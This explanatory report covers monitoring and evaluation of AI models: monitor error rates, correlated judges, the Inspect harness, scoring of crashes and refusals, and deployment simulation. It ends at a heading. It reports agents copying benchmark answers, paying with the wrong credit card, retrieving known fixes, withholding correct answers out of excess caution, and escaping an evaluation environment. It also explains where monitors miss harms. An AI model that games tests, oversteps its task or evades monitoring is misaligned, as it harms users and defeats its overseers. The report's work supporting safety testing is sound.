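# Safety evaluation and monitoring of AI models at production scale

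## What a safety pipeline has to do, and why rare harms are hard to catch

Safety evaluation is the testing an AI developer does before releasing a model, to find out whether it will help with dangerous tasks or act against the wishes of the people it works for. After release, the developer monitors real users' traffic for the same kinds of behaviour. Evaluation and monitoring together form a pipeline, a series of checks that each catch some harms and let others through. Both produce far more text than people can read, so software does most of the reading, and much of that software consists of other language models.

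### One request, from test to action

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he is writing a thriller and wants help with a poisoning scene. Over an hour, his questions shift from the plot to the dose of poison.

The model's answer depends first on work the developer did months earlier. Before release, engineers test the model on tasks using a harness, the software that runs the model, gives it tools, records what it does and scores the result. A rollout is one complete attempt at one task. If the task involves running code, the rollout takes place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Testing before release is the only stage that can keep a fault from reaching any user. For example, if the model gives away doses in a third of the poisoning tests, the developer can hold back the release or train the model further.

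Testing works best on frequent faults that somebody thought to test for. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It points out that most tests take place in controlled settings, that a model may answer the same input differently each time, and that some models can detect an evaluation. The variation between answers is enough to make a test unreliable. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which tested the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict from a single answer differed from the majority verdict over 20 answers on about 7.5% of prompts. Using three answers per prompt raised agreement to 95%.

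Once the model is live, the thriller writer's questions pass through inline monitoring, which consists of checks that run while the model produces its answer and can stop it. These checks usually use a classifier, a model that scores a request or an exchange for a given kind of harm. A probe is a very small classifier that takes as input the monitored model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. If the score passes a threshold, the system withholds the answer or cuts it off partway. Only an inline check can keep harmful text from reaching the person who asked for it, but the check has to be quick because the user is waiting, and it can use only the information available at that moment. A question about doses that looks innocent by itself will probably get through if the first half of the conversation took place yesterday from another account.

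The system then logs the request, the answer, any tool calls, and the scores. Logging doesn't prevent harm by itself, but every later stage depends on it. Rao and colleagues list several reasons why logs are inadequate. The components of a deployed system often run on separate machines and keep separate records, and the logs may hold personal data that the law or a customer's contract forbids the developer to share.

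Asynchronous monitoring uses those logs after the model has answered or acted, so it can trigger a later response but cannot take the answer back. Since nobody is waiting for the result, a large model can spend a minute on the whole conversation, or compare a month of conversations from one account, which gives it a fair chance of noticing the drift from plot to dose. Lateness matters less with an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools) if someone can undo the step or if the dangerous part of the task is still to come.

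Human reviewers read only the cases that automatic checks have flagged, so they never see a harm that the checks miss. They can settle questions that fixed instructions don't cover, such as whether a user really is a novelist. But they are slow, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring.

In the last step, the developer acts on what the pipeline has found, and may close an account, change a threshold, withdraw a model or notify an authority. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the person on duty at any hour. Apart from blocking the answer itself, these actions prevent only later harms. Someone also has to be responsible for acting, and this part of the pipeline seems to be the least settled. Participants in the workshops asked what the plan was once a monitor found an anomaly, and who could act on it. *Intrusion-Detection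 Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes an older version of the problem in computer security: when most of a detector's alarms are false, acting on each one is expensive, but ignoring them makes the detector useless.

### Counting errors when harm is rare

A good detector can give mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and the prevalence of harmful requests, meaning their share of the total, is 1 in 100,000. On an average day, 100 requests are harmful and 9,999,900 are harmless.

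A monitor with a recall of 90% catches 90% of harmful requests, so it marks 90 of the 100 and misses 10. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also marks 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless requests as harmful, or about 10,000. It marks some 10,090 requests in all, a flag rate of about 0.1%. Its precision, the share of marked requests that are harmful, is 90 divided by 10,090, or about 0.9%. A reviewer who opens marked requests at random will read about 111 harmless ones for each harmful one.

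With prevalence *p*, recall *R* and false positive rate *F*, the general formula is

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

When *p* is tiny, the second term of the denominator is much larger than the first. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1%, while a tenfold cut in the false positive rate would raise it to 8%. For half of the marked cases to be harmful, the false positive rate must fall to about *pR*, or nine in a million here.

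Statisticians call the habit of overlooking prevalence the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) calculated its effect on software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He assumed a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector missed nothing. At 1 in 100,000, about two thirds would be real. He believed, but did not measure, that security officers would quickly learn to ignore all alarms if few were real.

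Two figures often reported for a new classifier are of little use when harms are rare. One is accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) notes that a model can reach 99% accuracy without detecting a single rare event. In the example above, a monitor that never marks anything is right 99.999% of the time, while the monitor that catches 90 harmful requests a day is right only 99.9% of the time.

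Precision on a test set is also misleading, because harm is far more common in test sets than in traffic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misconduct by a model, corrects for this by recalculating precision at a prevalence of 8%. That figure is a rate of malicious user queries, which it uses as the nearest available stand-in for the rate of misconduct. This is much more realistic than a test set in which half the cases are harmful, but the monitor in the example would still have a precision of 98.7% at that prevalence, compared with 0.9% at 1 in 100,000 with the same recall and false positive rate.

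A classifier returns a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also marks more harmless ones. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, from one that marks nothing to one that marks everything. Suppose that lowering the threshold in the example raises recall from 90% to 95% and the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. The service then catches 5 more harmful requests a day and marks 40,000 more harmless ones, or 8,000 for each additional harmful request caught.

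False alarms also hide trends. Developers track daily counts of marked requests on dashboards and set alerts for unusual changes; participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe spoke of "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. If harmful requests doubled overnight from 100 to 200, the monitor's daily count would rise from about 10,090 to 10,180. Nobody would notice that increase, because chance alone moves a count of that size by about 100 from one day to the next, and real traffic also changes with weekdays and holidays.

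### A second check, and when it repeats the first one's mistakes

The standard remedy is a cascade of classifiers, in which one that needs little compute checks every request and one that needs more checks only the requests the first one flags. Suppose the second classifier in the example has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It receives 90 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests, and flags about 81 of the harmful ones and 100 of the harmless ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to 45%, but the second classifier misses nine more harmful requests, so the cascade catches 81 of 100. The dashboard also becomes useful, because if harmful requests doubled overnight, the count would rise from 181 to 262, far more than chance would explain.

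The calculation assumes that the two checks err independently, meaning that a harmless request the first check wrongly flags is no more likely than any other harmless request to be wrongly flagged by the second. There is good reason to doubt this, because the 10,000 harmless requests that reach the second check are the ones that most resemble harmful requests, such as toxicology homework and crime fiction. Whatever triggered the first check may also trigger the second. The table shows how the result changes if the second check repeats more of the first one's false alarms while its recall stays at 90%.

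| Share of the first check's false alarms that the second repeats | Harmful requests left | Harmless requests left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 50% | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| 96% | 81 | 9,600 | 0.8% |

In the last row the second check has made things slightly worse than no second check at all.

The 96% figure comes from an experiment on a different task, grading. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares fast classifier-like models and ordinary language models with human judgments on the same answers, essays and dialogues. Where one of the fast models, Jev, was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, while independent errors would have produced 50.3%. For a second fast model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Cascades from a fast model to a language model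 saved money but were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. The 96% covers only the most confident errors in grading, so it should not be applied to a safety monitor, but it does show that two checks with different designs can still make the same mistakes.

Adding judges helps less than one would expect because their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Kohli calculates the number of effective votes with a formula from survey statistics, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ), where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine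 judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise it above about 2.6.

The likely causes are things that language models share, such as pretraining data, model family and later training, which *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) names. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated between models that have the same developer or base architecture, and between models that are individually accurate. This is a problem for a developer who naturally picks the two best models available, perhaps its own, because those models tend to make the same errors.

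When a second check looks for what the first one missed, shared errors limit how much it can catch. Suppose an inline monitor and an asynchronous monitor each have 90% recall, and the second reads everything the first lets through. Together they would miss 1 harmful request in 100 if their errors were independent, but 10 if they missed the same ones. The second check should therefore use different evidence where possible, such as the model's activations or the account's history. It is also worth measuring its error rates on the requests that the first check passes to it. Developers can do this through shadow deployment, which means running the new monitor on live traffic and recording its decisions without acting on them.

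### The rule of three

Rarity also makes it hard for a developer to avoid much of this by testing the model so thoroughly that little harm is left for a monitor to find. If 1,000 test prompts produce no harmful answer, how common could harmful answers still be?

If the true rate is *p*, the probability of *n* clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this probability 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which medical researchers use for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at this confidence level. For 1,000 samples, 3/*n* is within half a percent of the exact value.

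If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 3 in 1,000. On a service with 10 million requests a day, that rate would mean up to 30,000 harmful answers daily. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 answers is 300 times rarer than the bound. A model with this fault would pass the test 99 times out of 100, and a model several times worse would usually pass too. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 test answers with no harmful ones among them.

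A test that finds no failures only limits how high the failure rate can be. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) make this point ("zero is not a rate") in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They trained a small model to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking timing information, then tested whether the training had made unsafe code rarer. With two thousand rollouts from each model, they typically saw no failures in either the original or the retrained one, so they couldn't tell. Settling the question by direct counting took a few hundred thousand rollouts. They also list published evaluations that found no failures, including one with 2,800 rollouts. By the rule of three, the true failure rate in that evaluation could still be as high as about 1 in 930.

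The rule holds only if the test prompts are independent draws from the same population as the live requests, which prompts written by a test team seldom are. The grader, the language model that labels each answer for misbehaviour, must also be able to recognise failures. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking any report of zero events for how thorough the detection was and how many patients took part. The rule also applies to each subgroup separately. If 50 of the 1,000 prompts were in Swahili, finding no failures among them rules out only Swahili failure rates above 6%.

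Developers write dangerous test prompts on purpose rather than sampling at random, so the same number of prompts gives a much stronger result. If all 1,000 prompts are attempts to get poison recipes and the model refuses every time, the 0.3% bound applies to such attempts, and a service that receives 100 of them a day should expect less than one success every three days. But the bound holds only for attempts like those in the test, and users keep finding other kinds.

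Forecasting partly addresses the problem of scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, so tests miss failures even when their queries perfectly resemble real ones. They estimate the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, fit a line through the ten highest values on a suitable scale, and extend it to larger numbers of queries. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. Reichherzer and colleagues instead shift the model's word probabilities back against its safety training until failures become common, count the failures, and use the count to calculate the original model's failure rate. Of their 41 estimates, 37 fell within a factor of three of the directly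 measured rate, using about 1,000 labelled rollouts or fewer. Accuracy within a factor of three or ten is enough for a developer to judge whether to worry, but both methods require the failure to be defined in advance.

### Coverage, cost, delay and reviewers' time

Every design trades off coverage, cost, delay and the hours human reviewers have available. Coverage is the share of traffic that at least one check examines, and how much of each conversation it examines. The cost is mostly computing. Delay is how long a user waits for an inline check, or how long a harm goes unnoticed under an asynchronous one.

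Pipelines use cascades to reduce cost. In the comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch, the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the fast classifiers and took 5 to 350 times as long. Suppose the second check in the example costs 100 times as much as the first. Running it on all 10 million requests would multiply the bill by about 100. Running it only on the 10,090 requests that the first check flags adds about 10% to the bill, and only the users who sent those requests wait for it.

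A developer can also save money by checking only a sample of traffic. Checking a random 1% costs a hundredth as much, but the sample includes on average only one of the day's 100 harmful requests, and on more than a third of days it includes none. Over months, such samples can show how common a harm is, but they will hardly ever stop one.

Reviewers' time is the hardest of the four to expand. Five reviewers who each work eight hours and need three minutes per case can read 800 cases a day. The single monitor sends them 10,090 cases, 90 of them harmful, and they will find about 7 of those if they pick at random. A cascade with independent errors sends them 181 cases, which they can read in under two hours, and they will find 81 harmful requests. If the cascade's second stage repeats half of the first stage's false alarms, reviewers picking at random will find about 13. Reviewers who start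 with the highest scores will find more, provided that the scores still separate harmful from harmless cases among those that both checks have flagged.

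## Running evaluations in parallel: Inspect and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

A test large enough to reveal rare failures would take too long to run one rollout at a time. Twenty thousand half-hour rollouts would take nearly 14 months. A harness therefore runs hundreds at once, usually on several machines, and much of its code handles the problems this causes. Machines run out of memory, model providers reject requests, and commands hang, and how the harness handles these problems affects both the score and the running time.

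### The parts of an Inspect evaluation

Inspect is an open-source harness from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its unit of work is the task, which combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. UK AISI describes the dataset as typically a table. Each row, called a sample, holds an input for the model and a target, which is either the ideal answer or guidance for grading. The solver is the code that gets an answer from the model, which can be anything from a single prompt to an agent that works for hours. The scorer grades the outcome.

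UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, a page of the Inspect documentation, includes a short example that uses hacking exercises in which the model must find a hidden piece of text. The solver gives the model instructions and a tool for running shell commands, with a two-minute limit per command, and then lets it generate. The scorer checks whether the answer includes the hidden text. The example also specifies a Docker sandbox. Docker runs programs in containers, which are isolated from one another but share one machine's operating system. Each sample usually gets its own container, so files that one rollout leaves behind can't help another.

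A rollout with tools runs as a loop. The harness sends the conversation so far to the model, and the model replies with a tool call or a final answer. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it in the sandbox, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back. The loop ends when the model finishes or reaches a limit on time, messages, cost or tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text). Because the model and the dataset are separate parts, a developer can test a new model on last year's dataset by changing one setting.

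### Connections, samples and sandboxes

During a rollout, the sandbox is idle while the model generates, and the model connection is free for another rollout while a command runs. Inspect therefore has separate limits on how many samples, sandboxes, and connections to each model can be active at once, as UK AISI's *Parallelism* explains. With Docker, the default limit is two sandboxes per processor, shared across all tasks. The sample limit is normally based on the connection limit. For tasks with tools, UK AISI recommends allowing more samples than connections, because some samples will always be running commands in their sandboxes.

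The number of connections depends mostly on the model provider's rate limit, a cap on requests or tokens per minute. Inspect searches for a suitable number automatically. According to UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*, it starts with 20 requests in progress per model and doubles that number until the provider first rejects a request for exceeding the limit, or until it reaches a maximum, 100 by default. After a rejection, Inspect cuts the number by a fifth and makes no further cut for at least 15 seconds. It then raises the number by about 5% for each round without trouble. Server faults and network errors pause the increases but don't lead to a cut, because sending fewer requests wouldn't end a provider's outage.

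Inspect also retries the rejected request, first after 3 seconds and then after waits that double each time, up to 30 minutes per wait. This exponential backoff keeps hundreds of rollouts from sending requests to an overloaded provider all at once. By default, the number of retries is unlimited. A request that the provider rejects ten times in a row will have waited about 51 minutes in total, and this delay does not appear in the scores.

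### How long 20,000 rollouts take

Suppose a developer wants to run 20,000 rollouts, each of which takes 30 minutes and uses 50 model calls and 1 million tokens. Many of those tokens are repeated, because every call resends the whole conversation. The full test requires 1 million requests and 20 billion tokens. The developer has 500 sandboxes, and the provider allows 10 million tokens a minute.

Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, relates these quantities. In any system that runs steadily,

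*L* = λ*W*,

where *L* is the average number of items in progress, λ is the rate at which items enter and leave, and *W* is the average time each item spends inside. With 500 rollouts in progress and half an hour for each, λ is 500 / 0.5, or 1,000 rollouts an hour, and the test takes 20 hours. But 10 million tokens a minute are enough for only 10 rollouts a minute, or 600 an hour, which makes 33 hours. The token limit binds, and buying more sandboxes would not speed up the test at all.

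At 600 rollouts an hour, the harness needs only 600 × 0.5 = 300 sandboxes. If it keeps all 500 occupied anyway, λ stays at 600, so *W* rises to 500 / 600 of an hour, or 50 minutes. Each rollout spends the extra 20 minutes waiting for the model. A time limit of 45 minutes, which would hardly matter in a small trial, would now cut off a typical rollout. Limits on tokens or messages don't have this problem.

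The law applies to model calls too. Suppose a 30-minute rollout makes 50 calls of 18 seconds each, for a total of 15 minutes. At 600 rollouts an hour, the provider receives 30,000 calls an hour, or about 8.3 a second. Multiplying that rate by 18 seconds gives an average of about 150 calls in progress. Inspect's default maximum of 100 would therefore slow the test further, and so would its default number of samples.

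| Settings | What binds | Rollouts per hour | Hours for 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults: at most 100 connections and 100 samples | Samples | 200 | 100 |
| 500 samples, 100 connections | Connections | 400 | 50 |
| 500 samples, 250 connections | Tokens | 600 | 33 |
| 500 samples, 250 connections, double token allowance | Sandboxes | 1,000 | 20 |

Two settings changes thus cut the test from four days to a day and a half at no cost. Too few connections can also raise the bill. Some providers store recent conversations briefly (Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for five minutes) and charge less for calls that build on them. If 500 rollouts shared 10 connections, each rollout would make a call only every 15 minutes. By then the stored copy would have expired, so each call would cost more and, as UK AISI warns, use up much more of the token allowance.

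Little's law describes averages in a steady state, but a real test has a beginning and an end. If a few six-hour rollouts start last, most of the sandboxes will sit idle while the developer waits for those rollouts to finish.

### Clusters, crashes and resumed runs

Under Inspect's default settings, running 500 Docker sandboxes at once would require a machine with 250 processors, so tests of this size usually run on a cluster. Kubernetes, an open-source system that many companies use for this, places containers on whichever machines have room and limits each container's memory and processor time. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes* package instead uses sandboxes rented from cloud providers, while Inspect itself runs on the user's own computer.

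A harness can also split the dataset into shards, each with its own worker process and log, and merge the logs at the end. NVIDIA's harness does this, and the example in its documentation splits 14,000 problems into 16 shards of 875. Users cannot combine sharding with automatic resumption, which is a drawback because large runs are the most likely to be interrupted.

If an Inspect run stops, the user can repeat the same command and the harness will schedule only the unfinished work. It also retries failed tasks automatically, up to ten times by default, according to UK AISI's *Eval Sets*. The harness identifies finished samples by their IDs. If samples are numbered automatically and the user's code shuffles them between attempts, sample 17 may no longer be the same question, and the harness could carry over the wrong result.

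If the whole process dies, for example because the machine runs out of memory, the log may be missing some finished samples. Inspect can rebuild the log from a separate database of finished samples, which it keeps for three days. Samples that hang are harder to handle because every retry may hang at the same point. The user can have Inspect record them as errors and close the run, and can limit how many it treats this way. Without that limit, a provider's outage could cause the log to list a half-finished test as a success.

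Long rollouts are expensive to repeat from the beginning. UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* describes a feature that saves the conversation, the agent's recorded state and selected sandbox files, by default every 500,000 tokens. In the example above, a crash would lose at most about half a rollout. The checkpoint doesn't include anything running in memory, such as a server the agent had started. The server may therefore be missing when the agent resumes, and a failure for this reason is weak evidence about the model.

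Someone also has to watch a run of this length. UK AISI's *Control Channel* describes commands that list each sample's current activity, how long it has been idle, and its errors, refusals and retries so far. The user can pause a run, cancel a hung command or restart a failed sample. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, has its own platform for Inspect runs. Its *Babysitting Evals (ACP Control Channel)* describes how a person can watch a run live on that platform and approve or reject the agent's tool calls. The watcher may itself be a language model, which might follow instructions in the tested agent's output. Inspect therefore withholds all text that the agent could have written unless the user asks for it.

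### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The largest published account of running such a harness across many models is an academic paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). It reports 21,730 rollouts with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. The benchmarks cover coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. A single benchmark could take weeks to run serially. The team cut this to hours by writing software that starts, configures and shuts down hundreds of virtual machines on Microsoft Azure.

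The average rollout cost about $1.84 and used about 115,000 tokens, roughly a ninth as many as a rollout in the worked example. At the same average price of $16 per million tokens, the example's 20,000 rollouts would cost $320,000. This estimate is crude because the models Kapoor and colleagues used ranged in price from $0.10 to $15 per million input tokens.

The study varies the model, the benchmark and the scaffold, which is the code around a model that turns it into an agent (the solver, in Inspect). Earlier comparisons usually changed more than one of these at a time. Kapoor and colleagues found that only two of the nine benchmarks had earlier results for four or more of the models with the same scaffold. A developer can connect a scaffold to the study's harness by providing one function that takes a task and returns an answer. The harness then records every model call and its cost.

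Raising the reasoning effort setting, which lets a model reason for longer before it answers, unexpectedly lowered accuracy in most runs. On a benchmark of data analysis tasks, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. The models in the study are now old, so these comparisons matter less than what the researchers learned about the test.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs produced 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, and the researchers used a language model to help them read the logs of four benchmarks. Some agents had looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, and copied the answer, which raises the score without any of the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Others had paid for flights with the wrong credit card. That would do real damage outside a test, and a scorer that checks only the final booking could miss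 it.

The team also used the logs to find faults in the tests. One scaffold for the airline customer-service benchmark had leaked data to the agent, and the team discovered this only after paying for many runs, which it then had to throw out. Another benchmark tells agents not to guess. Some models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, followed this instruction so strictly that they withheld correct answers they had found, because they weren't sure the information was sufficient.

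Other problems lay outside the benchmarks. Some providers replaced a model with a different version under the same name without notice, and services that pass requests on to several providers could supply versions with different numerical precision. OpenAI changed its interface, which broke several scaffolds at once. Faults like these can lower a score without any visible error, so complete logs are worth keeping even for tests that appear to have gone well.

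Newer models still take shortcuts. Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, examined runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real programming problems, and found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's correct solutions, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. When Cursor hid the projects' version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Although this is a vendor's own study, the result doesn't favor the vendor, since its own model's score fell the most. Network access also matters for safety, as became clear in July 2026, when agents being tested at OpenAI got out of their evaluation environment.

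### How memory and time limits change a score

Even a sound benchmark gives different results on different machines. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment the company began after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, did not match the official leaderboard. Anthropic was running the benchmark on a Kubernetes cluster, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

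The cause was how the cluster enforced memory limits. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor power for each task. Kubernetes reserves a set amount for each container and kills the container if it exceeds a separate limit. Anthropic had set both the reservation and the limit to the recommended amount, so a brief rise in memory use could end a rollout. The official leaderboard runs on a system that tolerates such rises.

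Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource configurations, from strict limits to no limit, with the same model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict limits to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict limits (p < 0.01).

Up to three times the recommended resources, the success rate hardly changed, because most of the rollouts that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while successes rose by almost 4, so avoided crashes can account for at most 1.6 points of the rise. The rest came from methods that the extra memory made possible, such as installing large software packages. In one statistical task, some models begin by installing the usual Python libraries, which exhausts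 a small container's memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed in either setting, so the memory limit can affect which of two models ranks higher.

On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each. Five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. The Terminal-Bench effect ran in the same direction for several Claude models, but Anthropic did not test other companies' models rigorously. It recommends that benchmarks specify the reserved amount and the kill limit separately, far enough apart to absorb brief peaks but close enough that scores at the two levels agree within noise. It also advises scepticism about differences under 3 points unless the setups match.

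Scores also vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 rollouts on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Repeating a test averages out this variation, but it doesn't correct for a memory limit, which affects every repetition in the same way. A developer could therefore run 20,000 rollouts and get a very precise but biased score.

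Time limits have a similar effect. Anthropic noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, although it did not measure the effect. For a safety test, the main danger is that tight limits make a model look weaker than it is. A model that fails to break into a practice server when it has 2 gigabytes of memory to work with might succeed on an attacker's computer with 64.

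Some tasks can also fail to run at all. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its models o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. The 23 missing problems are 4.6% of the benchmark, so each model's score on the full set could fall anywhere within a 4.6-point range, depending on how many of them it would have solved.

### Crashed, failed or refused

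A harness needs a rule for handling rollouts that end without a proper result. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four samples. The model gets one right and one wrong, the scoring code crashes on the third, and on the fourth the grader returns something the harness cannot interpret. If the run continues after the crash, Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2 because it excludes both unusable results. When an error interrupts the agent's work rather than the scoring, the user can have Inspect score the partial work instead of excluding the sample. If the third sample had failed this way and its partial work were scored as wrong, accuracy would be 1/3.

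Other harnesses make the opposite choice by default. According to *tinker_cookbook.exceptions.EvalError*, software from the AI company Thinking Machines counts a network, timeout or sandbox error as a failed attempt and scores it zero. It does the same when it can't read a grader's answer. The error stays in the record, so users can separate these cases later. NVIDIA's harness puts infrastructure errors in their own category.

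On an ordinary benchmark, counting a crash as a failure is the cautious choice because it can only make the model look worse. On many safety tests, it can make the model look safer, because the dangerous outcome is the agent succeeding. Suppose 1,000 rollouts test whether an agent will break into a computer when a user asks it to. The agent succeeds in 40, refuses in 300, tries and fails in 600, and crashes in 60.

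| Treatment of crashes and refusals | Calculation | Break-in rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both count as no break-in | 40 / 1,000 | 4.0% |
| Crashes left out | 40 / 940 | 4.3% |
| Crashes and refusals left out | 40 / 640 | 6.3% |
| Every crash counts as a break-in | 100 / 1,000 | 10.0% |

Whether to include refusals depends on what the developer wants to know. A user who sends such a request once will get a break-in about 4% of the time. Somebody who has found a way around the refusals might get closer to 6.3%, though the model may be better or worse at the tasks it refused. A developer who wants to know what the model can do should therefore report refusals separately, because counting them as failed attempts makes a capable model look harmless. By default, Inspect doesn't treat a refusal as an error and scores whatever the agent produced. If the developer changes this setting and the harness also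 retries errors, it will presumably make the same request again. A model that refuses 90% of the time would then have a 34% chance of complying at least once in four attempts.

Leaving out crashed rollouts is harmless only if crashes happen at random, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that they often don't, because heavy methods use more memory. Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous in 10% of rollouts, and half of those rollouts crash but no others do. Of 1,000 rollouts, 50 dangerous ones and 900 harmless ones finish, so leaving out the crashes gives a rate of 5.3%, about half the true rate. Retrying every crashed rollout until it finishes also gives 5.3% on average, but the log then appears complete, with 1,000 finished rollouts. UK AISI warns of this effect and advises users to check whether retried samples have different results from the rest. Inspect keeps the original errors,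 so users can make this comparison.

Averaging over repeated attempts can also hide missing results. If the grader scores one attempt at a sample but cannot score another, Inspect's default average uses only the scored attempt and reports no unscored samples. It also converts the label for a missing answer, which some scorers use for refusals, to zero. A safety team should count crashes, refusals and grader failures in the individual attempts before averaging. Inspect has standard labels for refusals, empty answers, wrongly formatted answers, grader failures and scoring failures, so the team mostly just needs to use them.

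By default, Inspect stops at the first error, which is impractical for a run of 20,000 rollouts, so users set an error tolerance. In the documentation's example, up to 10% of samples can fail, which would be 2,000 rollouts here. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 rollouts would appear in only about 20 of them, and all 20 could be among the crashes. Developers testing for rare harms should either set the tolerance well below the rate they hope to rule out or have someone read the crashed transcripts.

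UK AISI's *inspect log* describes two ways to correct an Inspect log when a fault is found after the run. The user can exclude the affected sample or give it the score an agent would get for doing nothing. Both options keep the earlier score and record who made the change and why. In a safety test, an agent that does nothing causes no harm, so the second option records the faulty rollout as evidence of good behaviour.

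## Replaying real conversations through an unreleased model: OpenAI's deployment simulation

Prompts written by a test team are seldom representative of real use, but a developer that has already released a model can take prompts from that model's traffic instead. OpenAI does this with a method it calls deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model writes the next response in conversations that people had with the current model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with how the models behaved after release.

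### The five steps

Suppose the thriller writer who asked about poisons was talking to GPT-5.2, and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 would have answered him.

OpenAI first samples user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. If it draws the writer's question about the dose, it deletes everything after that message. The remaining conversation, including the message, is called the prefix. Because the sampling is random, harmless and harmful requests appear in about the same proportions as in the old model's traffic.

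In the second step, the new model writes only the next answer, in an environment that imitates the live service. The earlier answers in the conversation are still the old model's, and the user can't respond to the new one. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

In the third step, an automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't tracking yet. In the fourth, OpenAI adds anything important to its list of categories, freezes a grader prompt for each category, and counts how many answers the graders flag.

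The paper writes *X* → *Y* for answers by model *X* to prefixes from conversations with model *Y*. GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2's old conversations is therefore 5.4 → 5.2. For a category *c*, such as harassment, *r*_c(*X* → *Y*) is the simulated rate, and *r*_c(*X*) is the realised rate once *X* is live. The forecast is that the two will be equal:

*r*_c(*X*) ≈ *r*_c(*X* → *Y*).

In the fifth step, after release, OpenAI runs the same frozen graders on the new model's live traffic. It can then check whether an unlisted kind of misbehaviour has appeared, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were. A grader's mistakes would affect both the predicted and the observed rates, so a forecast can look accurate even when the grader is wrong. The rates in the paper are the shares of answers that the graders marked, uncorrected for grader error.

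### Whose conversations OpenAI replayed

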